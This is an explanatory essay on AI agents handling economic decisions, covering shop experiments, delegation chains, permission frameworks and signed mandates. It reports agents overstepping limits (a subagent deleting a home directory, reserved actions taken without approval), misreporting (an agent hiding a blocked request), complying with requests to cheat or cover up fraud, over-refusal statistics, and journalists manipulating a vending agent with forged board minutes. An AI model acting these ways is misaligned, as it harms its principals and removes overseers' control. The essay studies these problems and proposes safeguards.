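# Who delegates to and governs AI agents in an automated economy, and how democratic control could be kept

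## What it means to delegate economic decisions to AI agents

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by using tools and taking many actions on its own. Most current agents run on a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, with added software that lets the model search the web, keep notes, send messages and spend money. Companies use agents to write code, run internal processes and serve customers. A small but fast-growing number of shoppers let agents buy things for them.

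Delegation means handing over a task and the authority to carry it out, while someone remains responsible for the result. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. People have delegated to employees, brokers and lawyers for centuries, and laws and customs have developed around those arrangements. Those laws and customs fit AI agents badly in some respects. This matters to the public as well as to the firms that use agents, because if agents come to do much of the buying, hiring and pricing, citizens and their elected governments will need some way to set rules for them.

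### A shop run by Claude

In 2025, in an experiment called Project Vend, Anthropic let one of its Claude AI models run a small shop in its San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for self-checkout. Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems, helped set up the shop, and its staff restocked it. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, who were Anthropic employees, over the chat service Slack.

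The agent lost money. When one customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, the agent said only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and for a time it told customers to send payment to an account that did not exist. An employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense when nearly all the customers were staff. The agent agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

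The follow-up report, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), describes how the business improved after newer models took over, the agent could see what each item had cost, and a second agent acted as its chief executive. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the shop opened branches in New York and London. Anthropic credits much of the improvement to a procedure that required the agent to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Anthropic also withheld access to a payment interface, so every purchase had to go through a person.

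The Wall Street Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025) describes a later test with outsiders, in which nearly 70 journalists bargained for three weeks with the agent in their newsroom. One journalist sent more than 140 messages to persuade it that it was a Soviet vending machine, and it announced a free-for-all. Another cited an invented company rule to get every price cut to zero. The agent bought a PlayStation 5, a live fish and several bottles of wine, gave them all away, and ended up with a loss of more than $1,000. That loss came under the older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, although *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) attributes it to the improved system. The improved system, which included the chief executive agent, arrived a week later. A journalist then produced forged minutes of a board meeting that suspended the chief executive's powers.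 The agents at first identified the minutes as a probable fraud, but they eventually gave in and made everything free again.

In the version that lost the money, a person had to approve purchases, but the console and the fish still arrived. The approval rule did not cover prices, which the agent set alone. Both models are well behind those on sale in late 2026, so their blunders are a poor guide to what agents get wrong now. The way powers were divided between the agent and people has dated much less. Andon Labs has since gone further with Andon Market, a San Francisco boutique. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports that an agent named Luna handles hiring, stock, prices and suppliers there, while human attendants greet customers and fill the shelves. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) likens Luna's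 position to that of a chief executive.

### The principal-agent problem

Booking a flight shows how delegating to an agent differs from using a tool. In an example from *Agentic Web* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a traveller on the ordinary web searches several sites, adjusts filters, compares tickets and pays. With an agent, the traveller asks for a flight to New York next weekend within a budget, and the agent does the rest, perhaps by dealing with other agents. The traveller keeps what *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) calls "goal autonomy", which is deciding what to achieve, and gives the agent "solution autonomy", which is working out how to achieve it and revising the plan as new information comes in.

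Much of the trouble with delegation comes from how agents pursue the goals they are given. Anthropic wanted a profitable shop. Nobody had asked its two agents for an illegal contract or thought to forbid one, but they were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of 400 pounds of onions in advance, until an employee told them that a 1958 American law bans onion futures.

Economists have long studied a general form of this difficulty, the principal-agent problem. An agent usually knows more about what they are doing than the principal they act for, and may want something different. A house seller, for example, cannot tell whether the estate agent held out for the best price or took the first decent offer. The usual remedies are commissions, references, audits and the threat of dismissal or a lawsuit. Several of these do little to influence software that earns no salary and owns nothing, so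 the principal has to rely more on training, instructions, restricted permissions and monitoring.

An AI agent's conduct can diverge from its principal's interests even if the agent has no selfish motives. Anthropic suspects that Claudius gave so much away because training the underlying model to be helpful led it to treat customers as a kind friend would. Putting another agent in charge as chief executive helped little, since it ran on the same model and granted requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them.

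In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, then traded real belongings for them with a budget of $100 each, without asking them to approve any deal. In the market whose deals were carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Anthropic also ran parallel markets that randomly assigned each person's agent a strong model (Opus 4.5) or a weaker one (Haiku 4.5). For the same item, a strong agent got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. One broken bicycle sold for $65 with the strong model and $38 with the weaker one.

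People with weak agents did not notice their disadvantage. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant fair to both sides, and people with strong agents gave 4.05. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no statistically significant difference to sales or prices. This was a pilot among volunteers at an AI company, so the exact sums are not very reliable. Still, people's instructions, their main means of controlling their agents, affected the results less than the model, which they did not choose and could not see.

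Reed and colleagues argue that AI agents are not just a new kind of staff, even though firms already answer for employees whose minds they cannot read. They give two reasons. First, agents are harder to predict than employees, because they do not reach decisions the way people do and may have a quite different tolerance for risk from the firm using them. Second, an agent's explanation of its decision, however plausible, may not match what produced it. Employees may also lie about their reasons, but managers have a lifetime's practice in judging human answers.

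### Who is involved, and what each of them knows

The developer is the company that trains the model an agent runs on. It controls the training and knows the model's limits and failures better than anyone, but it does not know what each customer will do with the model. The deployer puts an agent to work in its own business or service, and controls the agent's standing instructions, tools and spending limits. Reed and colleagues note that the firms adapting models for particular uses are often smaller and less technically able than developers, although they bring the model into the settings where harm occurs. The user gives the agent its goal and best understands what is at stake if the task goes wrong, but may know nothing about weaknesses the developer found months earlier. An affected party, such as a rejected job applicant or a supplier who loses an order, bears the effects without having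 instructed the agent.

One organisation can hold several of these roles. For the newsroom shop, the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms linked to AI, lists Anthropic as the developer and both The Wall Street Journal and Andon Labs as deployers and harmed parties. The journalists were customers with no authority over the business, and the agent's main failure was to treat them as if they had it.

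An agent can recruit other agents, which may call on further agents or people. The whole sequence, starting with the first human instruction, is a delegation chain, and longer chains are harder to follow. Reed and colleagues conclude that no single party sees how the whole system works, and that giving one party every duty would make it answer for things outside its knowledge and control. The result can be an accountability gap, in which harm occurs but nobody had both the knowledge and the control needed to be held responsible. Liability law has to decide who pays in such cases.

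The law and the research often use different terms for the same parties. The European Union's AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, uses "provider" for what most researchers call a developer, and "deployer" for what Reed and colleagues call the user. Gardhouse and colleagues follow the Act and separate providers of models from providers of finished systems. The terms correspond roughly as follows.

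| What the organisation does | Term in Reed and colleagues | Term in the EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Trains the underlying model | Developer | Provider (of a model) |
| Builds a product on another company's model and sells it | Deployer | Provider (of a system) |
| Puts the finished product to work in its own business | User | Deployer |

A bank that buys an agent to handle loan applications is therefore a deployer under the Act and a user in the research paper. From here on, "deployer" means any organisation that uses an agent in its own business or service, whether it built or bought the agent. "User" means the person who sets the agent's goal.

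### The agent economy

The agent economy is the part of the economy in which agents transact with each other and with people. *Virtual Agent Economies*, a Google DeepMind paper (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), describes it along two dimensions. The first is origin, or whether someone designed the agent economy or it emerged unplanned as people adopted agents. The second is permeability, or how freely events inside it affect the human economy and vice versa. Project Deal was designed and nearly impermeable, since its trades stayed among volunteers in one office. The opposite case, an unplanned and fully permeable agent economy, is the existing economy with agents taking part.

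Tomašev and colleagues expect something close to that opposite corner unless people act to change course. They worry that a permeable agent economy could pass shocks on to everyone else, such as the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading is thought to have set off a sudden collapse in share prices. But a completely sealed agent economy would be useless to the people outside it. Permeability depends on many actors' separate choices about where to let agents in, so changing it takes coordination.

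In online shopping, for example, agents can buy through a protocol, a channel that a shop opens specially for them, or use the shop's ordinary web pages as a human customer would. According to Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), which draws on the payments that this fraud-prevention firm screens, ordinary pages carried 15% of agents' orders in the second week of September 2026 and 80% in the last full week of November. Between those weeks, Meta launched Muse, an agent that uses ordinary pages. One company's product decision was enough to shift most of this traffic out of the channels designed for it, at least on Forter's network.

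AI agents still place very few orders. Forter counted 197 times as many orders by agents over the days around Black Friday as in the previous year's peak season, but the base was very low, and Forter sells services to shops that expect more such orders. Manic (2026), in *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday*, puts agents' share at about one order in 6,150. Low trust is part of the reason. Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, reports that 54% of adults have used AI for some shopping task, but only 23% trust it to handle transactions. Another reason is that agents often fail at the task. When the card company Visa sent 22 agents on 15 shopping trips each, only 57% of the trips produced a suitable purchase or suggestion.

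Delegation has gone much further inside companies, where outsiders see little of it, than at the checkout, where the public can watch it. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, found that 40% of respondents at organisations with revenues above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the figure stayed at 22%. Most of this work is in IT, knowledge management and software engineering. In Britain, the share of businesses using AI of any kind doubled in a year to 32%, according to *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (Ingham, 2026). The government's figures come from *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, 2026), a telephone survey of 3,503 firms, and do not show how many of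 those firms use agents.

### Four questions about control

Democratic control is the power of citizens, directly or through those they can vote out, to set, enforce and change the rules that agents and their principals must follow. That is too broad to check in any particular case. It becomes more useful when broken into four questions:

- Who may authorise an agent to act?
- Who can see what it does?
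- Who can stop it or reverse what it has done?
- Who can change the rules it works under?

In Project Vend, the people who delegated to the AI agent, Claudius, and oversaw it were nearly all in one building. The agent's authority was the least clearly defined part of the arrangement. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire an employee as a guard at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage, and a colleague had to tell it that it couldn't employ anyone. At Andon Market, hiring is part of the agent's job. The shop's operators chose this, but whether an owner's consent should be enough to let an agent make decisions about other people's livelihoods is a political question.

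Participants in Project Deal could review all their trades afterwards, but they still didn't notice that a weaker agent had cost them money. Anthropic found out because it had run the same market several times with different models and could compare the results. An ordinary customer can't make that comparison, though a regulator with the right data and staff perhaps could.

The onion contract was stopped only because somebody in the conversation happened to know an obscure statute. The newsroom agent's decisions were only partly reversed, because the newspaper returned the PlayStation but not the snacks. These problems matter little when an agent runs one refrigerator, and Andon Labs could end the newsroom experiment by switching the agent off. But Tomašev and colleagues point out that agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant, so people will often be unable to supervise them as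 they act and will have to set limits in advance.

Anthropic could rewrite its agent's procedures at any time, and doing so helped more than adding a chief executive. The journalists also changed the agent's rules, by forging a board's decision. An economy needs a way to tell legitimate rule changes from forged ones, and citizens need to be able to make legitimate changes even when the firms that run the agents object. Some researchers doubt that this power will last. They describe a "gradual disempowerment" in which people would lose influence as AI replaces them in work, government and culture, without any sudden takeover.

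## Deciding who may delegate and which decisions to hand over

Anyone who delegates a decision to an AI agent must already have the authority to make it. Consumers let agents spend their money and make choices for them, and mostly bear the results themselves. A firm delegates decisions it has the right to make, but they also affect customers, suppliers and staff. A public body has only the powers the law gives it, so an official who lets an agent decide is passing on authority that ultimately belongs to citizens.

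Agents also delegate to other agents and to people. Ride-hailing and logistics companies already use software to assign tasks to workers and set their targets. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites a growing literature that links such systems to stress and worse jobs.

Even consumers who use an AI agent may be giving more parties influence over their decisions than they realise. In *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, Stocker and Lehr (2025) use the term "shadow principals" for developers, platforms and advertisers whose interests shape an agent that supposedly works for its user. Someone who shops through an agent supplied by a marketplace may be letting the marketplace choose for them. Skilled users can build or adapt their own agents, but most people will use what a company offers.

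### Why competition pushes firms to delegate

Suppose two wholesalers each have an employee check the prices that their AI sales agents quote. Each would keep the check if it could count on the other to do the same. Then one drops it, starts answering customers in seconds instead of hours, and takes some of its rival's business, so the rival drops its check too. Market shares return to roughly where they were, but now nobody checks the prices, which neither firm would have chosen.

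*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) extends this reasoning to the whole economy. Firms that won't let AI guide their decisions fall behind those that will. Once firms have to match the speed of AI-run operations, they need still more AI, and people lose the skills they would need to take the work back. Eventually, shutting the systems down would cut off people's livelihoods. Each step looks sensible when somebody takes it, because it saves time or money. Tomašev and colleagues expect similar pressure in markets where agents compete for work, since an agent that skips expensive safety checks can offer a lower price or faster service.

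Hendrycks and colleagues offer no data for their argument, and firms have reasons to hold back from delegating, including the errors that models make. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) describes a test in which 19 models made long series of edits to documents from 52 fields. After 20 interactions, even the leading models of early 2026 had degraded the documents by 25% on average. Python code was an exception, and 17 of the 19 models handled it without loss. That exception fits McKinsey's finding that companies use agents mostly in areas such as IT and software engineering, and it suggests that errors will deter firms less as models improve.

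Tomašev and colleagues point out that rigorous monitoring in a high-stakes task can make an agent more expensive than a human employee. A firm that has to pay for its agents' mistakes will also be more careful about where it uses them. The lack of growth among smaller organisations in McKinsey's survey suggests that competition does not force every firm to use agents, though a year is a short time and small firms may feel the pressure later.

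All these restraints work only when the firm itself bears the harm. If a hiring agent wrongly rejects good applicants, the firm may never find out, and the applicants bear most of the loss. The competitive argument is therefore most convincing when the harm falls on outsiders. Rules that bind every competitor help most in those cases, because a wholesaler loses no advantage by keeping its price check if its rival has to keep one too. Tomašev and colleagues propose such "safety floors" for financial transactions and health data.

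### The delegation framework

Tomašev and colleagues list eleven characteristics of a task that bear on how to delegate it, without ranking them. Six of them (complexity, uncertainty, duration, cost, resources and constraints) would matter to any manager assigning work. The other five do most to settle what an agent may do unsupervised:

- **Criticality** is how much harm follows if the task goes wrong.
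- **Reversibility** is how far anyone can undo the result. A person can rewrite a draft email but can't recall one that has gone out.
- **Verifiability** is how easily and cheaply someone can check the result.
- **Subjectivity** is how far success depends on preference rather than fact.
- **Context** is how much background knowledge, often sensitive, the task requires.

Tomašev and colleagues would give agents standing permissions for routine, low-stakes work that is easy to reverse. For high-stakes work, an agent would get access only when it needs it and only for the length of the task, often after a person has approved. When nobody can check a result, the delegator should split the task until somebody can check each piece. The paper proposes this design but reports no trial of it.

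The framework also borrows two ideas from the study of human organisations. An authority gradient is a large gap in rank, skill or experience that stops people communicating properly. The term comes from aviation, where a junior pilot may hesitate to correct a captain. The senior person may also leave out details they wrongly assume the junior one knows. The zone of indifference is the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking about them. An AI agent's training and standing instructions set that range, and the agent complies with anything that doesn't trigger a safety rule.

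### How an instruction changes from A to B to C

Suppose a finance manager, A, asks an agent, B, to check this week's supplier payments and prepare them as a batch, but to issue nothing until she approves. B hands part of the work to another agent, C, with the message "complete the payment batch", which leaves out the condition that A must approve first. C has access to the payment system and pays the suppliers. The request looked routine and came from the agent above it, so C had no reason to question it.

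This example adapts a task from *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which gave teams of agents 600 ordinary office tasks. In each task, the user had reserved some actions for their own approval. Nobody tried to trick the agents. A single agent took a reserved action in at most 1% of tasks. With one level of supervising agents, the rate was 2.7%, and with three levels it was 19.8%.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a simple model of such losses. If each handover preserves the principal's intent with probability 1 − ε, the share lost after k handovers is 1 − (1 − ε)^k. At 3% per handover, about 14% is lost after five handovers and about 26% after ten. The rates in *MasDrift* climbed faster than this model predicts. A constant 2.7% loss per level would give about 8% after three levels, less than half of what Xu and colleagues measured. The deeper teams also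 had more agents and more handovers, so depth alone may not explain the difference.

Information also gets lost on its way back to whoever delegated the task. In an example from *Lost in Delegation* (2026), one agent asked another to fetch growth figures from the World Bank's website. The site blocked the second agent, which didn't report the problem, so the first kept sending requests that failed in the same way.

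To limit the damage, Tomašev and colleagues propose that each agent pass on only the permissions the next one needs. Xu and colleagues tried a version in which permissions narrowed as they passed down the chain. It blocked so much legitimate work that task completion fell by up to 36 percentage points. Checking every proposed action against the user's original request worked better. It reduced unauthorised actions with every model they tried and lowered completion by only 1.6 points overall.

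An agent's access matters as much as the wording of its instructions. Xu and colleagues report that in July 2026 a user asked an OpenAI coding agent to clean up one project folder, and a subagent deleted most of the user's home directory. OpenAI traced this to the agent's full access to the file system, which the request had not authorised.

Tomašev and colleagues also want agents to notice when a request is so ambiguous that they should stop and ask. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models on this with pairs of scenarios that differed in one feature, such as whether the agent could undo a deletion. Irreversibility made every model less likely to act, by 17 to 63 percentage points. Raising the stakes had no effect on one model, even though it agreed with human judges more often than any other.

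All ten models also asked permission less often when they carried out a task than when they judged a proposed action. For one model, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. The two settings differed in several ways, so the cause is unclear. When Pochampally gave three of the models explicit written rules about when to ask, they got at least 97% of the decisions right. The scenarios were short and artificial, but the results suggest that a principal should write down which actions need approval instead of trusting the agent to work it out.

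### Two agents and their permissions

The table shows how the framework scores two agents that a retailer might use. One reorders stock, spending up to $500 per order, and the other picks staff for redundancy.

| Characteristic | Reordering stock | Picking staff for redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| Criticality | Low: at worst, a few hundred dollars per order | High: people lose their income |
| Reversibility | Fairly high: the shop can cancel, return or resell most goods | Low: reinstatement is rare and doesn't undo the harm |
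| Verifiability | High: staff can compare orders with sales and deliveries | Low: no test shows that the right people went |
| Subjectivity | Low | High: managers disagree about what a good employee is |
| Context | Little: sales, stock and supplier data | A lot: personnel files, absences, relationships within teams |

The reordering agent can have standing permission to place orders. If checking an order takes $5 of a manager's time, checking every order saves money only when more than one in a hundred would otherwise waste the full $500. If a typical mistake wastes $50, the threshold is one in ten. Checking the totals weekly will usually be enough.

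However, the $500 limit applies to each order, so an agent that placed 40 orders in a day could spend $20,000 without breaking it. The permission therefore also needs daily and monthly caps, a list of approved suppliers, and a lower limit for goods the shop can't return. It should exclude powers that get round the limit, such as signing up for repeat deliveries or changing a supplier's bank details.

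The redundancy agent scores badly on all five characteristics. This suggests giving it access case by case and having a manager approve its list, though a manager who receives a finished list of names may simply sign it. People have zones of indifference too, and Tomašev and colleagues warn that overseers who get too many requests stop examining them.

Their rule about splitting tasks leads to a better answer. Some parts of a redundancy exercise are easy to check, such as adding up lengths of service, finding missing appraisals, or testing whether managers applied the same criteria in two departments. The agent can do these with temporary, read-only access to the records it needs. Decisions about how much each criterion should count and who should go can't be made checkable, however finely the task is split. People should make those decisions before seeing any ranking by the agent, and put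 their reasons in writing. The agent should have no access to payroll, staff accounts or the system that sends out notices.

None of the five characteristics covers whether the people affected agreed to the arrangement. The framework can account for their consent only through the legal and ethical constraints on a task. A supplier chooses to trade with the shop and can stop, but an employee facing redundancy has no such choice.

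### Whether people cheat more through machines

Another worry in the redundancy case is that a manager who would never write "get rid of the people who took sick leave" might happily tell an agent to keep the most committed staff, and not ask how it chose them. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, Nature, 2025) tested whether such vagueness encourages cheating. The paper reports 13 experiments in four main studies.

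In the first two studies, participants saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point they reported, so they could earn more by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves. Others delegated the reporting to a simple program, which different groups instructed in different ways. In study 1 (597 people), these groups had to delegate. In study 2 (801 people), they could choose, and about half delegated. The study 2 figures below leave out those who declined to delegate.

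| How participants gave instructions | People in study 1 / study 2 | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 152 / 205 | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each possible roll | 142 / 104 | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the program | 150 / 103 | About 50% |
| Set a dial between accuracy and profit | 153 / 99 | About 15% |

Honesty fell as the instructions became vaguer. Part of the drop may come from how the researchers counted honesty, since they classed only one of the dial's seven settings as honest. But the pattern held when they compared the reported rolls and when they relabelled the dial. The ordering of the four methods is more useful than the percentages. The sums were at most 60 cents per person, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often people would cheat when their job or reputation is at stake.

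In study 3, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, as users of today's agents do. By their own account, about a quarter of their instructions asked for some cheating, and they did not ask for more cheating from machines than from people. Scientific American quotes one participant who wrote that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad".

The larger difference was in how often people and language models obeyed. Among the 975 people recruited to carry out the instructions, about half refused when told to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. Three of the four language models complied with 98% of such requests, and the fourth with 79%. General reminders about honesty had little effect on the newer models' behavior. An explicit ban on misreporting, added at the end of the user's instructions, worked best.

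No other group appears to have repeated the experiments. The closest to a replication is the same team's Study 4, a tax exercise in which participants earned money, declared their income, and paid 35% of the declared amount to the Red Cross. The models again cheated on request more often than people did, though at a lower rate than before, around 60%. This time participants wanted slightly more cheating from machines, intending them to declare 83% of the income, compared with 85% for human agents.

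*I must delete the evidence* (2026) describes an experiment in which 16 models were told to protect a company's profits and then to help cover up fraud and violence. Twelve complied in at least half of the runs. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was one of the four that resisted, but it was also among the models that had almost always agreed to misreport die rolls. A model's refusal to help with a serious crime is therefore poor evidence that it will refuse petty dishonesty.

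Delegation can also improve people's conduct. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that delegating to agents made players more cooperative in a game where a group risks losing its money unless enough members contribute. The task and the form of the instructions seem to matter more than delegation itself. Köbis and colleagues therefore advise against interfaces that let people claim they didn't know how the machine would interpret their instructions. They also suggest making not delegating the default, since 74% of participants in studies 3 and 4 said they would rather do the task themselves next time.

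### Functions that nobody may delegate

Under a system of careful permissions, an agent may do a task if the safeguards are good enough. But there is a case for banning agents from some functions entirely, however capable they become. The usual candidates are coercion (arrest, imprisonment and the use of force), dismissal, and lawmaking.

One argument is that people are owed somebody who answers for the decision. A prisoner or a sacked employee can demand reasons from a person, challenge them in court, and sometimes see them lose their position, whereas an AI agent has nothing to lose. *The architecture of Responsible Autonomy in biological and artificial systems* cites a principle the United Nations affirmed in 1946, that following orders does not relieve a person of responsibility. If a machine carries out the order, there is no such person to hold responsible.

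Another argument for keeping people in enforcement roles is that they sometimes refuse. In the experiments by Köbis and colleagues, many people turned down money rather than cheat for someone else. A government that relies on officials and police officers must allow for some of them refusing. Models also refuse requests, but not always the right ones. *Blind Refusal* (2026) reports that models declined 75% of requests for help getting round unjust, absurd or illegitimate rules, even when they engaged with the reasons the rule should not apply. Enforcement agents that behaved this way would be a weak check on a bad law. Thousands of agents running on one model may also all comply at once, whereas officers each decide for themselves.

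Lawmaking is different again because no outside test can show that a law strikes the right balance between people who want different things. Agents can draft bills, find contradictions and estimate effects, but a law's authority comes largely from being made by representatives whom citizens chose and can remove.

One objection is that people often make these decisions badly. Managers have favourites, and officials give in to pressure. Studies have repeatedly found that human auditors bend towards what a client or superior wants. *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (2026) reports that AI agents almost never moved towards management's figure, and yielded even less when offered an inducement. The pressure was milder than in the classic studies of people, and the agents did give way when a colleague asked for a more cautious estimate. Still, an employee might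 reasonably prefer an agent like that to a boss with a grudge. Requiring a human decision can also become a sham, in which a person with no real control signs the form and takes the blame. Tomašev and colleagues use the existing term "moral crumple zone" for this.

This objection mostly doesn't apply to coercion and lawmaking, because the case for keeping them in human hands doesn't depend on people being more accurate than agents. If an agent gives better advice, a judge or minister can follow it and remain answerable for the result.

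Dismissal is the hardest of the three. It is a private decision in most firms, and accuracy matters a great deal to the people concerned. The European Union's 2024 directive on platform work requires a human to take any decision to suspend or end a platform worker's contract or account. That seems the right default for other employees too, provided the manager has the time and information to disagree with the agent, and the employee can use the agent's analysis to challenge the manager. The drawback is that some people will lose their jobs through bad judgement that an agent would have avoided.

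## Identifying, limiting and supervising agents at work

A retailer can cap its reordering agent at $500 per order, but a supplier who receives an order from that agent can't see the cap, who sent the agent, or whether its permission has expired. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) compare this problem to road safety, which depends on trained drivers but also on traffic lights and number plates that can be traced to a person. Much AI research focuses on changing how the agent itself behaves, which is the equivalent of driver training. Agents also need systems outside them that show whom they act for, hold them to their limits and let people step in.

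### From a login to a signed mandate

Ordinary apps already use some of these systems. When someone lets a calendar app read their bookings from an airline, the app can get a limited pass through OAuth 2.0, a widely used technical standard, and never needs the person's password. A companion standard, OpenID Connect, adds a token (a small digital record) that tells the airline who the person is. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose extending both standards to agents, in four steps:

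1. The person logs in to an identity provider, which issues a token that identifies them.
2. The person registers the agent with the same provider, and the agent gets an ID token of its own. This token can list what the agent is able to do and where it is known to fail. The company that supplies the agent could handle registration automatically.
3. The person signs a delegation token. It refers to the other two tokens and states what the agent may do, when the permission expires and where to check whether the person has withdrawn it. It can also give an address for logs.
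4. The agent presents the delegation token to a shop, a bank or another agent, which checks it with the provider before doing business.

The delegation token works as a mandate, a signed permission that outsiders can verify. To show why outsiders need one, South and colleagues describe an agent that logs in to a medical portal with a doctor's ordinary credentials. The portal treats the agent as the doctor and opens every record, including a video assessment by a specialist. The agent can only read text, so it produces a diagnosis without the video. It adds a standard caveat that it did not use all the information, but the doctor overlooks the caveat. If the portal had been able to identify the user as a text-only agent, it could have asked for a person to watch the video.

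The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets standards for the web, has an alternative format called Verifiable Credentials. It lets an agent prove one fact, such as that a real customer authorised it, without revealing other information and without a central provider that could log each transaction. OpenID Connect already has well-tested software for renewing and cancelling permissions. South and colleagues favour combining the two.

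Existing standards work even less well when agents appoint other agents. Chan and colleagues point out that an OAuth token belongs to one service, so it can't connect what an agent did at two shops or link a sub-agent to the agent that created it. They propose an ID for each instance of an agent, meaning one running copy that works for one user. Identifying only the model would give little information, since two instances of the same model can have different users, tools and instructions.

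### Limits that software can enforce

A principal can write the limits into the agent's instructions, but South and colleagues consider ordinary language too imprecise to be the only safeguard. A phrase like "sensitive data" means different things in different settings, and outsiders can sometimes get a model to ignore its instructions. They propose using conventional software to control which files, websites and accounts the agent can reach. A user might write that the agent can work on one project's folders but not the financial ones. A language model would turn this into a formal list of permitted and forbidden folders, which the user would correct and approve. The software would then keep the agent out of the forbidden folders even if someone tricked it into trying to open them.

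The lists this approach requires get long, differ from one system to the next, and work badly for open-ended tasks. For example, nobody can list in advance every step involved in "draft a financial report".

Payments are easier, because most limits on money are numbers, dates or names. *AESP* (Wang, 2026) describes open-source software that puts eight fixed checks between an agent and a cryptocurrency payment. The checks cover the payment's size, time, recipient, network and method, the remaining budget, the minimum balance, and whether the recipient is new. A payment that fails any check goes to the owner's phone or browser for approval. Raising a spending limit requires the owner's fingerprint or another biometric check.

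Wang sets two targets for the design, both of which are hypotheses to test. It should automatically block at least 90% of unauthorised payments while blocking or escalating no more than 5% of legitimate ones, and it should add less than a fifth of a second to a typical payment. The first target depends heavily on how people install the software. Wang states that the guarantee is void if the agent can reach the signing function without going through the checks. The budget counter must also be stored where the agent can't write to it.

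The eight checks test only whether a payment fits the mandate, so an agent that orders the wrong goods from an approved supplier, within budget, passes all of them.

### One purchase through three agents

Suppose the office manager of a charity asks a purchasing agent to buy 12 chairs by Friday for at most $2,400, and to get her approval before paying. The purchasing agent asks a sourcing agent to collect quotes and a payment agent to pay. For an auditor to reconstruct the purchase later, the records would need to include roughly the following.

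| Record | Who creates it | What it must contain |
|---|---|---|
| First mandate | Office manager | Her identity and the charity's; the purchasing agent's ID; her request, word for word; the $2,400 limit; expiry on Friday at 5 p.m.; the need for her approval; the right to appoint two agents, which may appoint no others |
| Sourcing mandate | Purchasing agent | Both agents' IDs; a link to the first mandate; permission to read catalogues and request quotes; no power to spend or accept terms |
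| Quote | Supplier | Its identity; the exact goods; the price of $2,280; delivery date; terms for returns |
| Approval | Office manager | The quote she saw; any alternatives the agent showed her; the time |
| Payment mandate | Purchasing agent | The payment agent's ID; links to the first mandate and the approval; one payment of $2,280 to this supplier; expiry after one hour |
| Receipt and log | Payment agent and supplier | Amount, time and order number; the IDs of all three agents; failed or refused attempts; the last date for cancelling |

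No agent can delegate more authority than it holds, and spending limits must also apply to its sub-agents' combined spending. If the purchasing agent gave two sub-agents $2,400 each, neither would exceed the manager's limit, but together they could spend $4,800. All the mandates therefore have to draw on one running total. Wang also caps a chain at five levels of delegation.

Narrowing the permissions at each step can block legitimate work, and Xu and colleagues got better results by checking each action against the user's original request. This is why the first mandate keeps the manager's exact words and the later ones link to it. The approval record also guards against lost conditions. If "after she approves" is lost before the instruction reaches the payment agent, a payment system that requires the record will still block the payment.

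Someone other than the agents should keep the log, so that the agents can't edit it. Even a complete log has limits as evidence. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) presents a method for finding which earlier messages and sources are relevant to a particular action, and tests it on simulated interactions. According to the paper, the recovered chain does not establish what caused the action inside the model or assign responsibility to anyone. An auditor could learn from the log that the sourcing agent read a misleading catalogue page before recommending the chairs, but would still have to judge whether the manager should have noticed.

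### How the chain breaks

A copied agent is hard to spot. If someone duplicates the purchasing agent and its signing keys, both copies present the same valid ID, and a supplier has no reason to refuse either. A shared running total would stop the copies from spending the budget twice, but a copy could still spend it on the wrong thing. Two orders placed at the same moment from different places might reveal the copy, if anyone compares them.

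OAuth was designed to let an app keep its access while the user is offline. This suits an agent that works overnight, but it also means that a charity's agent might go on ordering supplies after the manager who authorised it has left. Short expiry dates help, as does an internal register that lists each agent with a responsible person and a deputy. Closing an employee's account should cancel every mandate they signed or require someone else to take it over.

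When several agents and people share one login, as the doctor and the agent did in the medical example, the log records every action under the same name. The doctor can't prove which records she opened herself, and the portal can't block the agent without locking her out too.

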